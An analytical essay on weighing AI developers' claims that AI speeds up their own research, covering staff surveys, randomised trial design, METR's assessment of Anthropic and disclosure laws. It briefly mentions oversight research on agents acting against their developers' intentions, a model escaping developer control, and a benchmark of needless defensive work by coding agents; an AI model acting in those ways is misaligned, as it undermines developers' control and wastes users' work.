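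Weak evidence for a claim is not evidence against it. A survey with a likelihood ratio of 1 should leave a reader's estimate where it was, and one with a ratio of 1.5 should raise it slightly. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it thought the staff survey showed little about the risk but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Readers who expected almost no acceleration in 2026 needed a reason besides the faults of Anthropic's surveys.

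The case against discounting the figures themselves is weaker. By Greenblatt's formulas, an uplift of 1.55 makes models improve about 1.18 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues, in one version of their forecast, assume that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. If that is roughly what happened, Redwood's estimate was about right for the spring, and Greenblatt's mistake was expecting too little growth afterwards. A reader can discount the size of a self-reported gain and still take a steep rise in it seriously.

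METR's result also supports the direction of Anthropic's claims more than their size. A pace of 1.3 times the old one wouldn't have surprised the team, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate from benchmarks falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. One confirmation also doesn't show how often developers' claims like these are correct. Finding out would take a list of such claims, drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, and a count of how many proved correct.

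Having private data makes a developer's opinion more informative only if different data would have changed what the developer said.

How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of damage if uplift is large. It is worth taking if the chance of a large uplift is above 10%, so a regulator who starts at 50% should act without waiting for a better study. But a bank that needs to be 80% sure of a large gain before buying an expensive tool should wait, because a favourable survey would raise its confidence only from 50% to 60%.

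### A checklist, applied to the fourfold figure

The fourfold figure from Anthropic's March 2026 poll is a good test case because forecasters took it seriously but outsiders know little about how the company obtained it.

| Question | Answer for the fourfold figure | Effect on its weight |
|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | Output compared with having no AI. Redwood Research couldn't tell whether that meant speed on current tasks or total useful work. | Lowers it a lot |
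| Who took part? | 130 people on research teams: the right group for a claim about Anthropic, the wrong one for a claim about other firms. | Little change for Anthropic |
| What is the comparison? | The respondents' idea of their own work without AI. There was no control group. | Lowers it a lot |
| Does it rest on self-report? | Entirely. Anthropic later said that many people may not have thought hard about their answers. | Lowers it |
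| What is missing? | Redwood Research asked for the wording of the question and how long people spent on it. | Lowers it |
| Could the developer have chosen the best of several results? | Possibly, but it had also reported staff surveys for earlier models, so this one was fairly routine. | Lowers it slightly |
| Who gains? | It first appeared in a system card, where a high figure is awkward for a company with a safety threshold. | Raises it |
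| Does different evidence agree? | Partly. Kwa (2026) estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from code records for the following quarter. | Raises it |

The remaining step is to choose a claim, such as that uplift was at least 2, and estimate the two probabilities. If uplift was really below 2, the staff who reported 4 must have overstated it by a factor of more than two, which is quite possible. METR's survey respondents gave a speed gain 1.5 to 2.1 times as large as their gain in value, and the developers in its 2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Together, errors of these sizes could turn a true uplift of 1.2 to 1.8 into a reported 4.

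A median of 4 might have a 60% chance of appearing if uplift was at least 2 and a 40% chance if it wasn't. The ratio is 1.5, so a reader who began with a 50% probability that uplift was at least 2 would move to 60%. Kwa's estimate also uses Anthropic's data, for a slightly later period, but has different weaknesses. If it also warrants a ratio of 1.5, the reader moves to 69%. The reader can then be reasonably confident that AI had at least doubled what these researchers produced, but still has little idea whether the true figure was 2.5 or 4.

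## Design an internal study that outsiders could believe

Anthropic's fourfold figure came from a poll, which left readers unsure how large the gain was. A company could learn much more by randomly assigning AI models to its staff. Outsiders' trust in the result will depend mostly on choices the company makes before collecting data.

### Choose the quantity and the decision

The design of a study should start with the decision it will inform. A bank deciding whether to buy a coding tool needs to know the value gain for programmers like its own, compared with the tools they already have. A safety team checking a threshold needs to measure researcher uplift or, better still, the part of R&D acceleration that is due to AI. A developer deciding whether a new model calls for stricter safeguards mainly needs to compare what its researchers produce with that model and with the last one.

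The next step is to describe the quantity in one sentence that names the people, the work, the comparison, the period and the outcome. For example, a company might estimate "how much sooner research engineers get from an approved experiment plan to a usable result with the new model than with the old one, in the six weeks after the new model arrives". If the company only asks how much more productive its staff have become, it will have several answers to choose from at the end.

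It also helps to write down what result would change the decision. If a safety team would add safeguards at a productivity gain of 30%, its study should be large enough to distinguish that gain from zero.

### Choose what to randomise

**Tasks.** In METR's 2025 trial, each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. This design needs relatively few tasks, because each developer works under both conditions and it doesn't matter that some are faster than others. But it depends on developers' cooperation, and developers in METR's follow-up held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. Becker and colleagues also checked 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden and found that developers had used it in three, at least once apparently by accident.

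Timing single tasks also works badly when staff run agents in the background. Suppose an engineer gives an agent a task that would take her three hours by hand. The agent finishes in three hours, during which she spends 20 minutes guiding it and the rest on a second task. The agent's task shows no speed gain if measured by elapsed time, but a ninefold gain if only her attention is counted. Overall, she did 5 hours and 40 minutes of work in three hours, a gain of 1.9 times. A company can measure this overall gain by randomising whole weeks for each person and counting everything they finish.

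If a study assigns AI by person, so that each participant either has it for everything or goes without it, background agents cause no trouble. However, METR expects this design to put off even more of the keenest users and to need a larger sample. The gain can look too small if people without AI borrow scripts that a colleague's agent wrote. It can also look too large if they have to review the extra code their colleagues produce with AI. At the firm in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the load on each reviewer doubled.

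Assigning whole teams keeps most of the borrowing and reviewing inside one group, but few companies have many comparable teams. Four teams can be assigned to two equal groups in only six ways, so even the most lopsided result would occur by chance one time in three. Eight teams can be assigned in 70 ways, which lowers that chance to about 3%. The usual 5% test therefore needs at least four teams in each group.

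A company can also give a new model to every team in stages, with the order chosen at random. This is called a stepped-wedge design. It suits companies that already introduce their tools this way, and nobody has to give anything up. The analysis has to compare teams within the same week, because more teams have the model in later weeks, when productivity may also have risen for other reasons. The comparison ends when the last team gets the model, which may be too soon to measure slow outcomes such as finished research.

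Whatever the company randomises, it should compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, including people who never used what they were given. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the selection effect that randomisation removed.

### Compare each new model with the one before

The best way to avoid refusals is to give the new model to randomly chosen staff while the others keep the previous one. Few people will refuse to keep using the model they already have. The two groups can also use the same software with the model's name hidden, so enthusiasm for a new release has less influence on how they work.

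Google has run a test much like this. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a blind trial from September 2025, in which 29,000 users at the company got either a standard Gemini model or a version trained further on Google's internal data. After seven working days, those using the customised version had submitted 11–14% more code changes that involved the AI agent. A larger share of the code they accepted from the agent also remained in the final submission.

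The trial shows that a large developer can randomise models among its own staff quickly. However, some people with the standard model noticed the drop in quality and tried to get around the experiment to get the customised version back. A company can reduce this problem by starting the trial when a new model arrives, before anyone is used to it. Google also counted changes that involved the agent, which could rise simply because engineers wrote fewer changes by hand. Counting all changes would have shown whether total output rose.

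The design can cover more than two models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) randomly assigned professionals to work without AI or with one of 13 models of different sizes and ages.

A comparison of successive models can't show the total effect of AI. Suppose five trials in a row each show that a new model raises output by 10% over the previous one. Multiplying the results gives 1.1⁵, or 1.61, but that is the gain over the oldest model, which nobody has compared with no AI. The errors also build up, so if each trial has a margin of about 10% either way, the 95% interval for the product runs from about 1.3 to 2. Multiplying also assumes that staff would do much the same work with the fifth model as with the first.

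A company that needs the total effect of AI, perhaps for a safety threshold, can add a small trial comparing work with AI to work without it. METR suggests making such trials short and intense, or giving everyone fixed tasks so that participants can't withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI. But half a day on a set task may not resemble a month of research. Chan and colleagues rate trials that compare people, AI, and the two together as moderately feasible, partly because skilled participants are expensive to recruit, though AI developers already employ such people.

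### Choose outcomes beyond volume

The company should name one main outcome in advance. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found 187 different markers of productivity, though a single study typically used five. With that many to choose from, a company could almost always find one that had gone up.

The outcome being measured also needs room to improve. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used a US government order that suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Hua compared 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 with 8,908 who used the slightly older Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3). But over 90% of requests were merged anyway, nearly always by the person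 who had opened them, so even a perfect model could have added only a few points. Hua also measured the number of requests merged per week around six model upgrades. This number has no ceiling. It rose by 2.4%, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%, which does not rule out a useful gain.

Four outcomes would tell outsiders more than merged requests or lines of code.

Experienced people can judge finished work without knowing which group produced it. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of needless defensive work by coding agents, is a useful example. Its raters had at least five years of professional experience and saw the work in random order, with the models' identities hidden. A company could draw 200 pieces of work from each group, remove names and dates, and ask two raters how many days of a colleague's time each piece was worth. A dashboard that nobody needed should then score badly,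 however long it would have taken to write by hand. Raters may recognise an AI model's style, so they should also guess which group each piece came from. If they are right about half the time, the blinding worked. Blinding is easier when both groups used AI.

**Defects.** *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked merged code changes by AI agents and by people for 90 days, which is long enough to catch some problems that reviewers miss. Chan and colleagues suggest recording how serious each defect was, when somebody found it, and how closely a human had reviewed the work. Code that nobody examines will seem to have few defects, so the same people should audit random samples of both AI and human code. They should count defects per finished task rather than per line, because AI code that is twice as long with the same number of bugs has half as many bugs per line but is no better.

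The study can count **experiments that changed a decision**. Before each experiment, researchers write down what they would do next if they couldn't run it. Afterwards, someone outside the team checks whether they did something else because of the result. If a team with AI runs 40 experiments instead of 10 but changes course six times instead of four, it has run four times as many experiments but changed only 1.5 times as many decisions. An experiment that stops a bad project should count as much as one that starts a good one.

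A study could give several teams the same research goal and computing budget, then measure how long each takes to reach the goal. For example, the goal could be to train a small model to a set score with 20% less computing power than before. This comes closest to measuring R&D acceleration. The results must include teams that miss the deadline, or the slower group will look faster than it was. Few companies could assign many teams to the same problem, so the estimate will be imprecise.

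### Set the sample size

Task times vary a great deal, so researchers usually analyse their logarithms. A standard deviation of 1 in log time means that about two thirds of tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as the median task. Suppose the company uses the usual 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no difference, and wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If chance assigns the tasks, each group then needs

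number of tasks = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / (ln ratio)² ≈ 15.7 × SD² / (ln ratio)²,

where SD is the standard deviation and the ratio is how many times longer tasks take in the slower group. For a 20% difference, ln 1.2 is 0.182 and each group needs about 470 tasks. For a doubling, ln 2 is 0.693 and 33 tasks are enough.

A company can reduce these numbers by asking staff to forecast how long each task will take before it is randomly assigned to a group. The analysis can then adjust for differences in expected task length. Becker and colleagues did this, and their published interval implies that a standard deviation of about 0.62 remained after the adjustment. At that level, detecting a 20% difference takes about 180 tasks per group.

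Randomising people instead of tasks raises the numbers, because 20 tasks by one fast engineer are less informative than 20 tasks by 20 engineers. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (tasks per person − 1) × ICC.

The intracluster correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in task times that comes from differences between people. In practice, it is usually between 0 and 0.2. At 0.2, with 20 tasks per person, the design effect is 4.8. Each group then needs about 2,270 tasks, or 114 people, to detect a 20% difference.

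| Ratio of task times | Tasks per group, randomising tasks | The same, with time forecasts | People per group, randomising people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,730 | 660 | 415 |
| 1.2 | 470 | 180 | 114 |
| 1.5 | 96 | 37 | 23 |
| 2 | 33 | 13 | 8 |

Collecting more tasks from the same people soon stops helping. With an ICC of 0.2, the study would still need at least 95 people, down from 114, even with unlimited tasks per person. The formula also slightly underestimates the number of people needed when that number is very small, so *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests adding extra clusters. Here, that means recruiting a few more people than the eight in the bottom row.

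When tasks are assigned at random, differences in people's general speed largely cancel out. But the number of people still matters if AI helps some much more than others and the company wants to draw conclusions about staff who weren't in the trial. Becker and colleagues got a somewhat wider interval when they accounted for having studied only 16 developers.

Comparisons of successive models will usually need the larger samples. According to Hua, the experiment with 13 models found that a year of progress in AI cut the time for a task by about 8%. Detecting an effect of that size without forecasts would take about 2,260 tasks per group. That is a lot of tasks to time with stopwatches, but not a lot for a company that can log the work of thousands of engineers.

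A sample that is too small can also exaggerate the gain. Suppose a company sizes its study to detect a doubling of speed and collects 33 tasks per group, but the true speed ratio is 1.2. It then has only about an 11% chance of a statistically significant result. A measured ratio must be at least 1.6 to be significant, so the company would either find no significant effect or report a gain at least three times the true one.

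### Fix the plan and publish the result

Pre-registration means publishing the main outcome measure, the sample size, the rules for leaving data out and the analysis plan before anyone sees the results. The company should also commit to publishing the results by a set date, whatever it finds. Otherwise it could register ten trials and publish only the one with the best result.

If the plan is secret, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the file. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but when the company later releases the plan, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. The company could still publish 20 hashes and reveal only the plan for the trial with the best result, so it should number its trials and account for every one.

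The company should release the questionnaire, the analysis code and anonymised data with the results. Hua did so for the GitHub study, replacing the developers' names with codes. METR released the data from its late-2025 trial, and TFD used them to examine which tasks AI had helped with most in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). TFD estimated that AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save over an hour, and by 5% on the rest. That fits METR's suspicion that developers had withheld the tasks AI would help with most. TFD acknowledges choosing the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger difference. This is reasonable in an exploratory analysis, but the company should make such choices in advance.

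In a small research group, colleagues may recognise each other in the data even without names, so some data will have to stay private. An outside analyst can then do the calculations, ideally with the groups being compared labelled only A and B until the analysis is finished.

### Write a better staff survey

Companies will keep surveying their staff because surveys are cheap. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recommends surveying more people than the 16 in Anthropic's sample and giving more detail about respondents' access to the model. It also recommends neutral wording, so that the survey doesn't look like a way to rule out a risk.

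METR's most useful advice is to add a "very unlikely" answer, defined as less than 1%, or to let people enter any percentage. Anthropic's lowest option was any probability below 50%.

A company that wants to clarify some answers should follow up with a random sample of respondents, including those whose answers it likes. Anthropic didn't do this.

METR recommends that productivity surveys ask about value instead of speed, and prioritize managers or productivity researchers over individual engineers. Managers may have more grounded views because they have to decide what AI tools are worth to the company, but it isn't clear that they are less biased. In the Section survey of office workers, executives reported much larger time savings than their staff did. To test for bias, a company could ask managers to rate the output of several teams without telling them which teams had the new model.

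METR also proposes attaching real consequences to its question about what people would give up to keep their AI tools, so that some respondents would actually lose access for a month. If a company chose those people by lottery from respondents who had given the same answer, it could also make a fair comparison between a small group working without AI and similar colleagues who kept access.

Surveys are much more informative inside a randomised trial. Suppose staff with the new model report producing 40% more than staff with the old one, and blind raters put the difference at 15%. The company then knows roughly how much its staff exaggerate, and can allow for that in surveys it runs without a trial.

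### Answer the developers' objections

The study need not be expensive for a company that already controls which model its staff use. The company can assign models at random in software and take most outcomes from its logs. The main expense is rating the work. If two raters each spend half an hour on each of 400 pieces, rating takes 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time.

A company that won't randomise can at least test its method on a date when no tool was introduced. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who estimated that coding agents raised merged requests at Microsoft by 24%, repeated their analysis as if the agents had been introduced three months earlier. The estimated change was −1.1%, which is reassuring, although the interval ran from −10.6% to +8.6%. This check takes almost no extra work, but it can't detect a bias that began when the agents were introduced.

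**Delaying access to a new model reduces output, but the loss can be small.** Suppose the model raises output by 10%, and half the staff get it four weeks late. The company loses 0.5 × 10% × 4 weeks, or one working day of its total output. If only a tenth of the staff wait, it loses less than two hours, but the trial needs 2.8 times as many tasks in total for the same precision. A much better model makes the loss from each week of delay larger, but the trial can be shorter because large differences take fewer tasks to detect. The company should state in advance when it will look at the results and what would make it stop early, because repeated looks increase the chance of finding a difference that isn't real.

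A company worried about secrecy can publish a summary result, such as "Output rose by 12%, with an interval from 5% to 19%." Rivals would learn how much better the new model is, but little about how the company built it. If that is too sensitive to reveal before the model's release, the study plan can set a publication date shortly afterwards. Chan and colleagues consider data on AI's role in major decisions highly sensitive, but staff surveys and trials much less so.

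**The models change before the study ends.** Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their study in April 2026 because Microsoft was about to move most of its engineers off Claude Code. The least disruptive solution is to keep a small, randomly chosen group one release behind everyone else, and to draw a new group every few months so nobody stays behind for long. When a new model arrives, the group moves up to the one everyone else has just left. The study then measures the value of being one release ahead, and it can continue through any number of releases.

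Running both groups at the same time also protects the result from software faults. Hua notes that a problem with Claude Code in April 2026 affected both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the week after Opus 4.7 came out. Researchers comparing results from before and after the release could have blamed the new model, but if they had run two groups at the same time, the problem would have affected both.

The company should log the date and model version for every task, so that others can tell what it tested. Researchers often leave this out. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reviewed how published experiments with coding agents report their methods and found only five that gave the date of the experiment.

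## Give outsiders enough access to check the claim

Even if a company assigns its models at random, fixes its plan in advance and publishes every result, outsiders have only its word that the data are complete unless someone who doesn't work there checks. The most thorough check so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026.

### What METR could see

Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment, according to Chan and Huamani. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The material also included Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up and its forecasts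 for a future model, according to a list from METR that Mowshowitz quotes.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but did get free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. METR is funded by donations, though five AI developers, including Anthropic, have given it access and tokens over the years.

Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance, so it had to use Anthropic's own benchmark scores. A dishonest company could have supplied false scores, but they would have had to match its training records and what about 15 people said in interviews. Honest mistakes are a bigger worry. For example, if a company let its newer models work longer on each question than its older ones, the newer ones would look too good, and a reviewer would notice only if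 the records showed the difference.

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on that material.

### How fast the models were improving

The public part of METR's case rests mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, scores that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19.

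The internal data made a difference here because they show when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Suppose a company finishes two models six months apart and the second scores 6 points higher, a pace of 12 points a year. If it releases the first immediately but holds the second back for three months, an outsider going by release dates will see a gain of 6 points in nine months, or 8 a year. Outsiders also never see models the company doesn't release. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9.

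The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the benchmarks' difficulty. Another weakness is that Anthropic's newer models get nearly everything right on a growing number of benchmarks, so fewer can still show an improvement.

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 may be misleading.

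METR also uses a different baseline from Anthropic's safety policy. METR's is the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes the policy's as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 1.2 times the average over METR's baseline period, an acceleration of 1.9 on METR's measure would be about 1.6 on the policy's.

METR based its overall judgement that the pace had roughly doubled partly on other evidence, most of which it couldn't publish. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR is uncertain how closely progress on these tasks tracks progress on messier work.

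### How METR argued for a cause

METR had no control group because it couldn't compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that didn't use AI. It had to look at what else could have sped up the company's progress and judge how much each factor could explain.

METR had the records to check the obvious alternative explanation, larger training runs, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Growth at the old rate can't explain it either, because a company that triples its training compute every year gets about the same improvement from it each year.

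Hiring is harder to rule out, and one Anthropic researcher thought it was probably the biggest factor. But if new ideas get harder to find, as Cotra argues, a company needs more researchers each year just to maintain its pace, so hiring explains an acceleration only if the company has been hiring faster than before. For example, if a research team grew by 80% a year both before and after October 2025, it would have needed all of that growth to keep its progress steady, and something else would have to explain any speedup.

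But if ideas weren't getting harder to find, ordinary growth in staff and computing power could explain a good deal. METR was able to compare these explanations with Anthropic's records of headcount and compute. Readers can't follow how it did so because, according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. METR calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter.

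If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was. Alternatively, removing AI today would cut the pace from 2 to 1.2 times the old pace, which gives the AI speedup of about 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues calculated. Both figures are below 2, but Cotra still thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the policy's test is whether the overall pace has doubled and AI is a plausible cause. On a stricter reading, in which AI alone has to double the pace, METR's central figures put Anthropic just short.

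Comparing stages of model training would test the explanation better. If AI caused the speedup, the stages where staff use it most should have sped up the most, and those where it hardly helps should have changed little. If hiring caused it, the stages that received the new people should have sped up. METR gave no public figures for separate stages. It reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

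Anthropic could also give METR a real control group by releasing its next model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the other teams. METR could then watch the rollout and analyse the results.

### What readers couldn't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items.

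These items are central to the question. An estimate of algorithmic progress would show how much Anthropic's research had sped up, excluding the effect of larger training runs. Bottlenecks affect whether it can speed up further. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further speedup over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

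Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In October Anthropic had also said that it kept some safety information private because malicious actors could use it. METR reported the company's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

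The reason is good for some of the material, because a rival that learned which bottleneck Anthropic had just overcome would know where to put its own researchers. It is weaker for a ratio, such as how much faster algorithms improved this year than last, because a rival would learn almost nothing about method from it. METR had already disclosed in its headline that the company was going about twice as fast.

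METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain what to make of it. Readers lose more from the redactions as a result, because another competent reviewer might have drawn a different conclusion. Few other people can help interpret the evidence, since even Cotra, who works at METR, hadn't seen the unredacted version.

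A second team could review the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and write down its own estimate before reading METR's. Readers could worry less about METR's judgement if the two estimates were close, such as 1.9 and 2.1, while a gap as wide as 1.3 to 2.5 would show them how much the result depends on who does the judging. Neither team would have to publish any confidential information beyond its estimate.

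Anthropic also withdrew part of the assessment midway, a check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR hadn't reached any conclusion by then, so Anthropic didn't suppress a METR finding, although it may well have known the split from its own records. The missing check has little bearing on whether progress doubled. It matters more for judging Dario Amodei's call on September 12, while METR was at work, for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The check would have shown how much of Anthropic's own computing power went to safety.

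One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Declining the offer removed any direct reward for pleasing the company, but anyone still discussing a job has a reason to be agreeable, and on such a small team one person's leanings can have a noticeable effect. METR handled the problem about as well as it could have, short of taking the person off the project.

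The dependence on future access is more serious because it affects everyone on the team. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect how much companies let it see in future. An evaluator in that position may hesitate to call a redaction unjustified, even if that evaluator would never change a number. There is also a selection effect, because Anthropic invited METR, and a company that expected an embarrassing result could choose not to invite an evaluator.

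These limits give little reason to think METR's estimate is too high. METR published an estimate that put Anthropic at or near its safety threshold, which a reviewer mainly trying to please the company might have avoided.

### Other kinds of access

How much reviewers can learn from inside a company depends on the terms of their access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. Reviewers with a single document can judge whether its argument is coherent and whether the public version is faithful to it, but not whether the company left evidence out of both versions.

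Reviewers who try the models can produce their own evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

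The pilot shows that four competitors will sometimes give the same evaluator access at the same time, though it didn't measure acceleration. A joint exercise that did would be very useful, because METR could calculate the same ratio for each company by the same method, and readers could see whether the companies whose staff rely most on AI had sped up the most. Each company might also worry less about helping its rivals if they all disclosed the same things.

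Embedding outside reviewers in the company gives them more access. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team has, along with company hardware and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Redactions are still possible, as the November assessment showed.

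An embedded reviewer can find things that nobody would have thought to request. With a login, the reviewer can search for all staff surveys directly instead of relying on an employee to decide what counts as a survey. But reviewers who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions. Rotating the reviewers or using several organisations would help. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

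| Kind of access | Example | What outsiders can check | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published data | Anthropic's June essay | Arithmetic, definitions and wording | What it measures and releases |
| Regular reports on agreed measures | Proposal by Chan and colleagues | Trends under fixed definitions | The underlying records |
| One private document | Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Whether the argument holds together | The evidence in the document, and publication |
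| Use of internal models | METR's pilot with four developers | What the models can do | Most data on how research is going |
| Internal data and interviews | METR's November assessment | Whether progress sped up, and likely causes | Individual requests and redactions |
| Employee-like access | METR's six embedded staff | Records that nobody thought to request | Whether the arrangement continues |
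| Legal powers | A subpoena from Congress | Whatever the law covers | Much less |

### Measures that companies could report regularly

An assessment like METR's takes months, and its result soon goes out of date. Regular reports would take less work. Because everyone would agree on the definitions in advance, a company also couldn't switch to whichever measure had risen most. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Four are especially useful for checking claims about acceleration.

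The most direct measure is the yearly improvement in compute efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same benchmark score. Suppose a company needs a third as much computing power as the year before, and the next year needs only a ninth as much as that. Its yearly gain has risen from 3 times to 9 times. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the company has doubled its pace, making two years' worth of its old progress in one. Larger training runs can't inflate this figure, because the benchmark score is held fixed. Better data or more researchers can raise it, so an increase doesn't show that AI was the cause. Chan and colleagues rate the measure as moderately to highly feasible, depending on whether companies have to run new tests and train new models.

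The distribution of compute shows what a company uses its machines for. As AI takes over research, a larger share of compute should go to running models for the company's own staff. A rise in that share from 5% to 20% would show that staff were relying on AI much more, but not how much they benefited. Outsiders can roughly estimate the distribution from public sources. The check that Anthropic withdrew was a version of this measure, with compute divided into capabilities and safety.

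The capital share is spending on computing as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development. It should rise if machines replace researchers, but it also depends on prices. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If the price of computing doubles and nothing else changes, the share rises to 86%, even though AI is doing no more of the work. Anthropic's heavy spending on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 could have had this effect.

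Time-tracking software would record how researchers divide their time between activities such as coding, designing experiments and checking AI output. This would help with one of the weakest points in Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift, the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. A company can no longer measure how its staff worked before they had AI, but it could start recording before the next big change. Chan and colleagues note that the company would have to manage privacy concerns, and staff might also work differently if they thought managers were using the records to judge them.

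Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together because each has different weaknesses. For example, compute efficiency could start improving faster because of AI or because of hiring. Hiring alone would be a poor explanation if researchers were also spending less time coding and more computing power was going to internal use, while AI would be a poor one if neither had changed.

Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it in confidence, possibly publishing only industry totals. They list the distribution of compute and the capital share among the promising candidates for this approach. But an industry-wide figure can hide the company that matters most. If three developers are improving their models 1.1 times as fast as before and a fourth 2.1 times as fast, the average is 1.35, and readers can't tell from it that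 one developer has more than doubled its pace. A government could publish the highest figure without naming the company, though people in the industry might guess which it is.

Companies would still be reporting on themselves, so an auditor could check a random sample of the records behind each report, as financial auditors do with invoices. This would take much less time than a full assessment.

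### What the law can compel

METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge leaves developers much control over the terms. A law could remove that control if it covered claims about acceleration, but the state laws passed so far mostly don't cover them directly.

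California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks by what a model might do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, and by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. The definition doesn't include faster research, so a developer that published an inflated staff poll as evidence of productivity probably wouldn't break this law.

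SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company is complying with its framework. If the framework includes a threshold for acceleration, a company that lied about reaching it could be breaking the law. However, the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect a company that wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" when its best estimate was just below 2.

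The law lets a company remove trade secrets from the documents it must publish, but the company must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. METR's table did something similar for its assessment. A rule like this would be worth applying to every published figure on acceleration, because an investigator could later check whether the withheld evidence supported the claim.

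New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A gradual doubling in the pace of research is unlikely to count as an incident, so this law too would probably apply to a claim about acceleration only through the developer's framework.

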